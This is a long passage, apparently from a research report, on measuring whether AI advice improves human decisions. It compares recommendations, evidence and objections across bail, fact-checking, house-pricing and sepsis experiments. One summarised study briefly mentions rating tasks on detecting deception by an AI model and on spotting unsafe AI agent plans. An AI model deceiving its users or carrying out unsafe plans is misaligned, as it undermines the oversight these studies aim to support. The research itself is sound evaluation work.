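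Time saved matters only if the decisions are at least as good. A judge would save the most time by accepting every forecast without opening the file. One of Bo and colleagues' designs gave people the model's reasoning but left them to work out the answer it supported. They took longer but became better at rejecting bad advice, an improvement that measuring only time saved would miss.

Agreement with the AI is the most misleading of these measures because it looks like evidence of good use. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decided whether arrested people had to pay cash bail. In a random half of cases, they saw a recommendation from an algorithm based mainly on age and criminal record. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases in which they saw it and 69.9% of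 the cases in which they did not, so most of the agreement was not due to the algorithm's influence. Seeing the recommendation did not detectably change the share of wrong decisions.

### Accuracy and the Brier score

The basic measure of good judgment is accuracy, the share of decisions that match the reference standard (the answer that researchers count as correct). Accuracy ignores how sure people were, which matters when a doctor has to choose between treating now and ordering another test. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes this into account:

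Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability a person gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases and always says she is 80% sure of her diagnosis. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If a critic's objections lower her confidence to 65% in every case without changing any diagnosis, her score worsens to 0.18. If the objections instead make her 90% sure when she is right and 50% sure when she is wrong, her score improves to 0.06. Her accuracy is 80% in all three cases, so measuring it alone would not detect either change.

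### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

An overall accuracy figure also hides where people gained and lost. Researchers can split it into two parts. The first, q1, is the share of cases people get right among those the AI gets right. The second, q0, is the share they get right among those the AI gets wrong. If the AI is right in a share *a* of all cases, then

accuracy = a × q1 + (1 − a) × q0

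The table gives an invented example with 100 cases, of which the AI gets 80 right.

| | Correct when the AI is right (80 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | Total correct | q1 | q0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 58 | 12 | 70 | 72.5% | 60% |
| People with a recommendation | 76 | 4 | 80 | 95% | 20% |
| People with gap-finding advice | 66 | 14 | 80 | 82.5% | 70% |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100% | 0% |

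Both kinds of advice raise accuracy from 70% to 80%. Per 100 decisions, the recommendation adds 18 correct ones where the AI is right and loses 8 where it is wrong. Gap-finding advice adds 8 correct decisions where the AI is right and 2 where it is wrong. The recommendation would therefore produce higher accuracy than gap-finding advice if the AI were more accurate, and lower accuracy if it were less accurate.

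Even when total accuracy is equal, there are reasons to prefer the group that corrects more of the AI's errors. An AI tends to repeat a mistake in every similar case, so one wrong assumption about when joint diseases begin could affect hundreds of appeals. Independent human decisions also make errors easier to find. If each case has only two possible answers, people with a recommendation disagree with the AI in 8 cases, and a perfect reviewer of those cases would raise accuracy to 84%. People with gap-finding advice disagree with the AI's undisclosed verdict in 28 cases, where the same review would raise accuracy to 94%. The recommendation therefore removes most of the chance to improve accuracy through review, although no real reviewer is perfect and 28 reviews take more work than 8.

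Neither group does better than the AI alone, so the example shows no complementarity, which requires the human and the AI together to do better than either alone.

People can also reach the same accuracy either by following the AI often or by telling its good advice from its bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the two. In the two-answer version of the example, people with a recommendation give the AI's answer in 92 cases. If they had picked those 92 cases at random, they would have been right about 75 times, so choosing which advice to reject added only 5 correct decisions. People with gap-finding advice match the AI's answer in 72 cases. If those cases had been random, they would have been right about 63 times, so their own judgment added 17 correct decisions.

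A low q0 does not prove over-reliance, because cases that mislead the AI may be hard for people too. Checking this requires a comparison with the unaided group. Another approach is to record each person's answer before and after they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance when someone starts with the right answer and changes it after wrong advice. If the first answer already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. Bo and colleagues also count switching from one wrong answer to another, so the two definitions can give different rates for the same data.

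Asking people for an answer before they see advice changes how they use it. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used this kind of procedure, so their results may not apply to a judge who sees "72% likely to be dismissed" on opening the file. Comparing q0 between randomly assigned groups avoids the problem because it needs only the final answers.

### Fewer corrections in real data

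*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions. The tasks included answering factual questions, detecting deception by an AI model and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Each "committee" answer was the most common answer among three raters.

In one condition, called Top-N, raters saw an AI's three best candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. They could not see which answer the AI ranked first or how confident it was. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. Accuracy rose from about 76% to 84% when the AI was right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when it was wrong.

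Top-N is still a recommendation, but it names three outcomes instead of one. The alternatives rarely helped raters notice when the AI's top candidate was wrong, which was their purpose. When the top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in the deception task and 16% of the time in a task about which of two replies a person would prefer.

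A second design divided each question into subtasks and was meant to leave the uncertain ones to people. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but accuracy when the AI was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The design was meant to involve people, but the AI left them little to do. On questions about different cultures, it had already filled in answers to 96% of the subtasks.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record showing random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But less able raters are unlikely to explain the main result, because they should have done worse whether the AI was right or wrong. The evidence for single tasks is weaker. Accuracy on unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Top-N, but only 11 people made the unaided judgments on that dataset.

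The split is also imprecise because Shi and colleagues classified each question by the answer the AI gave on its own, which was not always the advice that raters saw. For two of the datasets, the AI could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting people.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these measures need a reference standard. The disability appeal has none, so researchers would have to use a substitute.

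The most direct substitute is an expert panel. Several experienced judges decide each case separately, without seeing the AI's output, and their majority view becomes the reference standard. Experts who see the output may anchor on it, which would make the AI look more accurate than it is. A panel that splits six to four is much weaker evidence than a unanimous one, so researchers should report close cases separately. A panel also cannot detect mistakes that the whole profession makes.

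Researchers can plant errors in case files, much as CriticGPT's developers did in code, and count how many judges notice. Because the researchers planted the errors, they know what the judges should find. They can also use unaltered files to measure how often judges raise false alarms. The test covers only errors that someone thought to plant, and it favours a critic trained on similar ones.

One can also give several judges the same file and see whether they agree. If they reach opposite results, at least one of them is wrong. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes learning from decisions on which experts are consistent, but only where the consistency comes from expertise. Experts may also agree because they share a bias.

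Agreement between judges is a particularly bad way to compare recommendations with gap-finding advice. Suppose two people independently decide each of the 100 cases in the table, with the same accuracy as their group. Two people given recommendations would agree 86% of the time, and two given gap-finding advice 69%, although both pairs are equally accurate. The first pair agrees more often largely because both people make the same errors when they follow the AI's wrong recommendations.

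Courts can also count reversals on appeal. These come from real cases, but losing parties do not appeal every bad ruling, and higher courts often defer to the trial judge on questions of fact. A tool that helps judges write rulings that are harder to overturn could also lower the reversal rate without making the outcomes fairer.

Checking a random sample of rulings can reveal errors even in cases that nobody appeals. *Quality review of mass adjudication* describes such a system at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5–10% of draft opinions for review by staff attorneys, who told the judges about legal errors before the opinions were issued. In a trial of advisory AI, reviewers could check rulings made with and without AI advice in the same way, not knowing which were which.

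The reviewers would have to be independent of the body they assess. The Board reported an accuracy rate of 94% for 2018, a year in which its output rose by 62%. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, rejects that accuracy rate. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later recommended that the Board document how it calculates the rate and involve more than one official in the calculation.

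### Selective labels

In some fields, researchers can check judgments against later events, but often only for some cases. A judge can learn whether a released defendant was arrested again, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Rejected grant proposals pose the same problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes how people's decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe.

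Evaluating decisions only by their visible outcomes can reward the wrong behaviour. If a judge jails more people, fewer of those released will usually be arrested, even if many of those jailed were harmless. A risk score that only made judges harsher could therefore appear to have improved their judgment.

The statistician Kosuke Imai and his co-authors on the Dane County study partly solved this problem. They count two kinds of error, which are releasing someone without cash bail who is then arrested and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested without it. The second kind can't be observed directly, but a randomized trial can still show whether it became more or less common. This table is based on counts from Imai (2024), a talk with the same title as the paper.

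| Per 100 cases | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, later arrested | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| No cash bail, not arrested | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Cash bail required | 25.2 | 25.6 |

We can't know what share of the defendants would have stayed out of trouble if released without bail, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these defendants either went free without bail, and so appears in the second row, or had to pay bail unnecessarily. The group with the score had 0.7 more of them in the second row, so it must have had 0.7 fewer unnecessary bail decisions. It also had fewer later arrests in the first row, which brings the total to just under two fewer errors per 100 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

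The calculation works only if the score affects defendants through the judge's decision and in no other way. Defendants must not know whether the judge saw the score, because knowing might change how they behave. The method can also weight the two errors differently if a court considers unnecessary bail worse than a missed arrest.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, although no court let it decide. In about 9% of the cases without the score, the algorithm recommended release but the judge required bail, so nobody knows what those defendants would have done without bail. The researchers therefore calculated a range of results from the best and worst possibilities. They could still conclude that the algorithm alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judges did.

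Under this method, whether a decision is correct depends only on what the defendant would have done without bail. Some people would be arrested whether or not they had to pay bail. Requiring it from them achieves nothing, but the method counts that decision as correct. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of risk scores and proposes one that considers what would happen under each decision. Estimating both possibilities generally requires stronger assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person with and without bail.

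The approach could also work for grants. Suppose a funder randomly divides its proposals between an aided panel and an unaided one, and each panel funds the same number. If the aided panel funds four more projects that succeed, it must also have rejected about four fewer that would have succeeded. The funder would still have to wait years and agree on what counts as success. The method doesn't help with the worker's disability appeal, because no outcome ever becomes visible.

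### What a fair trial needs

A fair comparison needs four arms: unaided people, people with a recommendation, people with gap-finding advice, and the AI alone. Without the unaided arm, nobody can tell whether either kind of advice helped. The AI-alone arm shows whether involving a person improved on the AI's own results, and it adds little work because researchers only have to run the AI on the same cases.

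Both kinds of advice should come from the same AI. Otherwise, the trial may only show that one model is better than the other. Researchers should also calculate q1 and q0 in every arm from the same AI verdicts, even if people in the gap-finding arm never see those verdicts.

The group without AI should get as much time as the others and the same chance to revise. Otherwise, researchers may credit the AI with corrections that come from a second look.

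Small differences in how researchers handle data can produce false results. Shi and colleagues found that leftover data had given some unaided committees about seven members instead of three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so the unaided group looked better than it was. On another dataset, their software discarded 26% of the unaided answers because of formatting, compared with 0.08% of answers from one of the aided groups. This difference accounted for most of that aided group's apparent advantage. The researchers corrected both problems before publishing.

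A trial also needs enough cases in which the AI is wrong. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a q0 of 60% and one of 70%, each arm needs about 350 decisions on such cases. That means nearly 1,800 decisions in total per arm if the AI is right 80% of the time, and about 7,000 if it is right 95% of the time. The trial needs even more if the same people make many of the decisions.

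Researchers can reduce these numbers by selecting more cases that the AI gets wrong. Bo and colleagues, for example, gave good and bad advice equally often. The overall accuracy in such a trial is a poor guide to accuracy in real use, but researchers can put q1 and q0 into the formula with the AI's real accuracy. This assumes that people treat the advice as they normally would. Over a long trial, they may notice that the AI is often wrong and start ignoring its advice.

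Studies should test the people who will use the tool. Twenty of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review tested novices, who have less knowledge to check an AI's answer against than judges or doctors do.

Whether to randomize cases or judges depends on the kind of advice. In Dane County, the same judge decided some cases with the score and others without it. That design would work less well for advice that points out gaps. After three reminders to look for a specialist's letter, a judge may start looking for one in every file, even without the advice. The unaided rulings would then improve too, and the trial would understate the benefit. Assigning each judge to one kind of advice avoids this but requires many more judges.

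Assigning people instead of cases also lets researchers test their skill after the aid is gone. Everyone decides a set of cases unaided, works in their assigned arm for several months, and then decides a new set unaided. Suppose doctors who used recommendations fall from 70% to 66% accuracy, while those who worked without AI rise from 70% to 72% through practice. The recommendations then left doctors six points less accurate on their own than they would have been without AI, even if their accuracy was excellent while the software was running. This loss of skill matters when the system fails or a new disease appears, and it also makes doctors less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

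Advice that points out gaps could teach people what to look for, but it could also make them depend on it, so the final test should include some incomplete files. A doctor who is used to software that lists missing tests may diagnose as well as ever from a complete file but no longer notice when a test is missing.

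## Do people decide better with evidence and objections than with a recommendation?

Across several experiments, people given evidence or objections instead of a recommendation were usually less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, but they were seldom more accurate overall. Most of these experiments tested evidence for and against each answer, or criticism of people's views, rather than notes about missing documents such as the rheumatologist's letter.

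### Checking facts with and without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the widest range of designs. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked online workers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict.

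The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while unaided individual workers were right about 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3% of the time. It therefore made sense to leave those sentences to people, and the main experiment tested what help people should get.

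Ten groups of about 72 workers took part. One had no help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows the share of correct answers in four of the groups.

| What workers saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
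| Two opposing cases (debate) | 64.9% | – | – |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. One chart in the paper puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.)

Quotations the AI selected helped people decide when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but led people to rely on it far too much when it was wrong. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference, so the benefit probably came from having the AI find the relevant passage.

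Workers shown the debate format did no better than workers without help. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained their model to argue both sides. The debate also had twice as much text as the next longest display, so many workers may have ignored it.

The advantage of quotations is uncertain. They produced the only statistically significant improvement among nine displays (p = 0.023), which could be luck with that many comparisons, and they did not significantly beat most of the other displays. In a larger follow-up, 264 workers with quotations were right 75.1% of the time, but some of them had practised in the earlier experiments. When their majority vote decided the 280 uncertain sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when workers without help decided the uncertain sentences and 87.7% for the AI alone. This is one of the few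 clear cases of complementarity, although much of the gain came from choosing which sentences to give to people.

The quotations could also have steered workers towards the AI's overall verdict, because the researchers took them from a run that had reached that verdict. Perhaps the quotations did little harm because a quotation can be accurate and useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

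The benefit disappeared as people got better at the task. In a later round, practised workers without help got 74.1% of the uncertain sentences right, and quotations no longer helped. The fullest display, which included the AI's verdict and its confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Judges and doctors already have years of practice, so this result may be more relevant to them than the original gain.

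### Pricing houses

In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, 302 laypeople each classed 12 houses as low, medium or high in price. One group saw evidence for and against each price level, another saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it, and a third saw that same evidence without the prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
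|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Gave a different answer when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

Hiding the prediction was not enough to improve decisions. In a separate experiment in which 95 people explained their answers, those who saw evidence for an unnamed price often ignored it, apparently because they could not tell which price it supported. A judge could likewise ignore a note that the family doctor recorded swelling in early summer if the judge did not know that it concerned the date of onset.

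People with evidence on all three prices had the best Brier scores and took no longer than the others. But even they scored slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always being 50% sure. The researchers had chosen houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people less likely to follow the model.

When the model was right, people given evidence on all three prices were about 7 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than people given a recommendation. When it was wrong, they avoided its answer about 21 points more often, though some of them will have chosen the other wrong answer. By a rough calculation, recommendations would produce more correct answers overall if the model were right more than 76% of the time, even if everyone who avoided its wrong answers had chosen the correct one.

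Tian and colleagues also used house prices to test their critical-thinking dialogue, with a model that was right 80% of the time. They assigned 402 people to work alone, with a recommendation, with evidence on all three prices, or with the dialogue. Everyone with AI help used it for ten houses.

People who had the dialogue followed the model's wrong answers 54% of the time, compared with 67% for people with a recommendation, but they also missed its right answers more often (28% versus 20%). Over ten houses, they therefore gave about 0.6 fewer correct answers on the eight that the model got right, and at most 0.25 more on the two it got wrong.

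Recommendations and evidence each made people significantly more accurate than working alone, but the dialogue did not. These gains were mostly on medium-priced houses, which were the most common. When the researchers weighted the three price groups equally, no form of help made a significant difference.

People who saw only the evidence, with the model's prediction hidden, switched to that prediction almost as often as people who were shown it. When people's first answer differed from the prediction, those who saw it switched to it 41% of the time, compared with 39% for those who saw only evidence on the three prices and 24% for those with the dialogue.

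People also found the dialogue harder work, rating its mental demand at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the recommendation. Of the 102 people who gave a usable comparison, 75 would have preferred a recommendation and 22 preferred the dialogue. Some complained that the dialogue gave too much information or made them doubt themselves, while those who preferred it liked thinking for themselves first. After the help ended, the dialogue group's accuracy had not improved significantly more than that of the other groups, so there was no sign that the dialogue had taught people more about pricing houses.

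Feedback can build on a person's plan without systematically criticizing it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts and Zhang, 2025) compared an AI that recommended investments with one that commented on the user's own plan and reasons. The comments led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommendations took less effort and gave people more new ideas. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which describes the same two tools, reports that people diversified their portfolios slightly better and made fewer trades with the comments. They also seemed to feel more ownership of those decisions, whereas they tended to blame the AI when its recommendations turned out badly. An AI that starts from someone's plan may be less likely to mention options the person hasn't considered.

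### How accurate the AI is

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) varied the AI's accuracy within a single experiment. The 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, a task people had got right about 80% of the time in a pilot study. The AI was right 90% of the time for half of the groups and 65% for the rest, and participants were told its accuracy. It acted as a recommender, an "analyser" that gave evidence for and against each category, or a devil's advocate that always criticized the user's answer, even when the AI agreed with it.

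People were most accurate with a recommendation when the AI was 90% accurate and with the analyser when it was 65% accurate, though the analyser's lead was statistically significant only over the devil's advocate. The analyser and the devil's advocate both reduced over-reliance on the 65% AI, but the devil's advocate also made people miss more of that AI's right answers. People were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate at either level of accuracy. Each group had only a little over 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

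*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), co-written by the inventor of evaluative AI, reports an experiment in which 290 laypeople judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. Some people had no help, some explored evidence without a recommendation, and three groups received different versions of a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. People who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per set, while those given a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds.

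The results line up fairly well with the AI's accuracy.

| Experiment | AI right | Which helped accuracy more? |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 50% | Evidence |
| Jain and colleagues | 60.5% | Evidence, by a small margin |
| Ma and colleagues | 65% | Evidence, but not significantly |
| Benk and Miller | 70% | No significant difference |
| Tian and colleagues | 80% | No significant difference |
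| Ma and colleagues | 90% | Recommendation |

We would expect this if withholding a recommendation mainly makes people less likely to adopt the AI's answer, right or wrong. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the table does not show the exact accuracy at which recommendations become better. That threshold also depends on how good people are without help, so a 70% accurate AI could be a poor adviser to an expert but a good one to a beginner.

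*Confirmation bias* (2025) found a similar trade-off when people answered questions with a language model. In an exploratory analysis, when the model was wrong, people who saw arguments from it did better than those who did not. But overall, people were less accurate than the model alone.

### Equal accuracy but different errors

Two groups can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before saying "yes". The second quantity is the criterion:

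c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here H is the share of real themes that people accept, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A lower c means people need less evidence to say "yes".

All three kinds of recommendation made people more willing to say "yes", lowering their criterion by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with having no AI. Exploring evidence without a recommendation did not change the criterion significantly. Suppose someone without help accepts 70% of real themes and 30% of false ones. If her criterion falls by 0.34 and she can still tell them apart equally well, she will accept 81% of real themes and 43% of false ones. With equal numbers of each, her accuracy hardly changes, from 70% to 69%. But if "yes" meant "guilty", she would falsely accuse 43% of innocent people instead of 30%.

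Whether a lower criterion is harmful depends on which error is worse. More false convictions in criminal trials would be a serious harm, but more false alarms in screening for a treatable cancer could be reasonable if the screening also catches more tumours. Benk and Miller's results are therefore a reason to check both false alarms and misses, but they do not show that the criterion people use without AI is the right one.

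### Objections in groups

Groups complicate the question because members can persuade one another as well as respond to the AI. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had 350 people in 120 small groups predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Every group saw an AI recommendation. Most groups also had a devil's advocate run by the language model GPT-3.5, which argued against either the recommendation or the group's majority view. It either asked questions only at the start or joined in throughout the discussion.

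Only the version that argued against the recommendation throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points, and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). No version significantly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations.

The researchers had trained the AI without data on Black defendants with few previous offences, and it was right about only 37.5% of these defendants in the experiment. The devil's advocate did not reliably help groups decide about them, although this was where objections to the AI were most needed. It had access to the AI's recommendations but not to information about what was missing from the AI's training data.

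Groups with the most effective devil's advocate talked longer, but they gave their own performance the lowest ratings and found their teammates' information less useful. Some participants grew tired of the repeated objections. Every group received a recommendation, so the experiment did not test whether objections could replace one.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested objections from an AI that had no verdict of its own. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post, with the relevant facts split among the members as in Roberto's hidden-profile task. In two of the three conditions, GPT-5 summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. The researchers had not given it the candidates' ratings.

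With this help, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. When GPT-5 wrote to the whole group, members shared an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate instead of 1.7. This fits Roberto's good results with assigned advocates.

Part of the gain may have come from more agreement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to be unanimous. The experiment also combined three kinds of help and gave no group a recommendation, so it cannot show how much the objections contributed or whether a recommendation would have worked better. But it suggests that an AI can help an appeal panel or a grant committee by getting members to say what they know, without forming a view of the case.

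### How far laypeople can stand in for experts

People pricing houses online know less about their task than judges and doctors know about theirs, and they have little at stake. They also work from a short list of facts that the AI also has, so the AI cannot point out a missing document, and they have no private knowledge to weigh against its evidence. House prices are a convenient test because researchers can recruit hundreds of people and look up the answers, but the task leaves out much of what gap-finding advice is for.

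Laypeople probably follow bad recommendations more readily than experts do, though expertise does not remove the problem. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI displayed a wrong answer without an explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 75.5% of the workers'. Without AI, the two groups did not differ significantly.

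Objections may also help experts more than other people. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the dialogue reduced over-reliance only among people who said they knew something about the property market, were very familiar with AI, or had a university degree. They may have found criticism of individual facts easier to follow. But the researchers compared many subgroups, and self-rated knowledge is a weak measure of expertise.

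Other results are less encouraging. In Jain and colleagues' study, quotations stopped helping workers once they had practised, and the veterinary radiologists who recorded their own diagnoses first hardly used the AI's advice. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but recommendations lowered their criterion as much as other people's. These were laypeople solving word puzzles, so the result does not show how a radiologist's criterion would change.

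The software was also much weaker than what is available in late 2026. Tian and colleagues' critic was a simple statistical model that filled in sentence templates, and Ma and colleagues' devil's advocate only highlighted words that counted against the user's answer. Current language models can explain why a particular fact matters and respond to a doctor's reply, which might make their objections more useful. They also give more accurate recommendations, which makes it harder for objections to help more than a recommendation would.

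## What is known from medicine?

Several experiments have tested AI advice on doctors instead of laypeople. The most direct one compared a single recommendation with two less directive kinds of advice, and the single recommendation did best.

### One treatment, several options, or treatments to avoid

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines the treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Intensive care doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

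The AI in the study chooses among 12 plans, which combine four choices about fluid with three about vasopressors. It finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, works out what share of them died under each plan, and recommends the plan with the lowest share. (Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, so a plan's death rate partly reflects who received it. Matching similar patients only partly corrects for this.)

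The researchers estimated from the records of 6,928 patients that following the AI would have led to better outcomes than the treatment the patients received. But this advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely, which are the kinds of cases doctors most want help with.

The researchers therefore built their experiment around six complex cases from real records. 228 American critical care physicians each treated four to six of these patients, choosing among 14 to 16 plans. Each physician was randomly assigned one of three kinds of advice and decided one case without any. A panel of five sepsis experts, who did not see the AI's output, had already scored every plan from 1 to 7. A choice counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient scored higher.

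| Advice | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |

The only statistically significant difference between these groups was that physicians given a recommended treatment did better than those shown options to avoid (p = 0.002). Their lead over physicians shown options to consider (p = 0.14) and over unaided physicians (p = 0.077) could be due to chance. Neither list of options made a detectable difference compared with no advice.

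Even the significant result looks weaker under the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which used the full 7-point scores and so also accounted for how bad the other choices were. The p-value for the same comparison was 0.049, and the recommendation's lead over no advice also shrank.

### How physicians improved on poor advice

The recommended treatment was optimal less than a third of the time, yet the physicians who saw it chose optimally in more than half of their decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this to "advice adaptation", in which a doctor adjusts their decision towards a recommendation without adopting all of it.

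To measure this, they laid the plans out on a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other. A plan was "adjacent" to the recommendation if it matched on one treatment and was one step away on the other. For example, if the AI recommends stopping fluids and all vasopressors, a physician who stops the fluids but keeps one vasopressor has chosen an adjacent plan.

When the AI's recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it chose adjacent plans 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians. When it was good, the figures were 21.3% and 48.7%. So the physicians who saw recommendations seem to have adjusted the poor ones more than the good ones. But they still showed some over-reliance. They chose the AI's exact plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the plan was poor.

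Physicians given options to consider saw lists that always included the recommended treatment and one or two others. They chose a listed plan far more often than unaided physicians did, whether the list was good or poor. Physicians given options to avoid made the opposite mistake of rejecting good treatments. They chose good treatments 4.1% of the time when the AI warned against them, compared with 15.5% for unaided physicians.

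Advice adaptation is a plausible explanation, but the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it rests on six cases. The explanation also depends on how the AI went wrong. When the recommendation was poor, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away, so many of the poor recommendations must have been near misses. Moving partway towards a near miss can improve a decision, but moving towards a completely wrong recommendation would probably make it worse.

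### Were the lists a fair test of gap-finding advice?

Both lists named outcomes, so neither was gap-finding advice. The list of options to consider gave two or three, much like the Top-N lists that Shi and colleagues tested, and the list of options to avoid gave outcomes to reject. None of the three groups received reasons or objections. Gap-finding advice for one of these patients might have pointed out that nobody had checked how well the heart was pumping, or that more fluid would help only if the last litre had raised the blood pressure.

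The experiment counts against one argument for gap-finding advice, that doctors reason more for themselves when software is less directive. Of the seven doctors who wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, five had received a single recommendation. Among the doctors told what to avoid, 23 said they would rather know what to do. Some of the doctors given several options were confused when the options contradicted each other. A recommendation is quick to read, and it can itself serve as an objection when it conflicts with a doctor's plan.

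*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes a study that would be a closer test because it presents arguments on both sides. It was still collecting data in 2025. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five cases with a single recommendation and an explanation, then five more with two competing diagnoses, each backed by a persuasive argument. Everyone gets the single recommendation first, so any improvement on the later cases could come from practice. Both formats name diagnoses, so the study will not test the effect of listing missing facts.

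### AI Consult, a tool that looks for errors

The largest studies of a tool that gives something like gap-finding advice come from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check their work during visits.

Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field of the patient's record, such as the history, the tests or the diagnosis, the model reviews everything entered so far. It returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, and the clinician can ignore it. Red means a serious safety concern and opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the plan or keep it.

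Some of these alerts only point out gaps, such as a red alert for missing vital signs. Others are closer to recommendations, such as an alert that an antibiotic is unnecessary. The green tick is also a kind of verdict, because it shows the clinician that the model detected no problems.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians in each clinic would have it. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

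| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Fewer errors per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 8.8 |
| Tests | 10% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7.2 |

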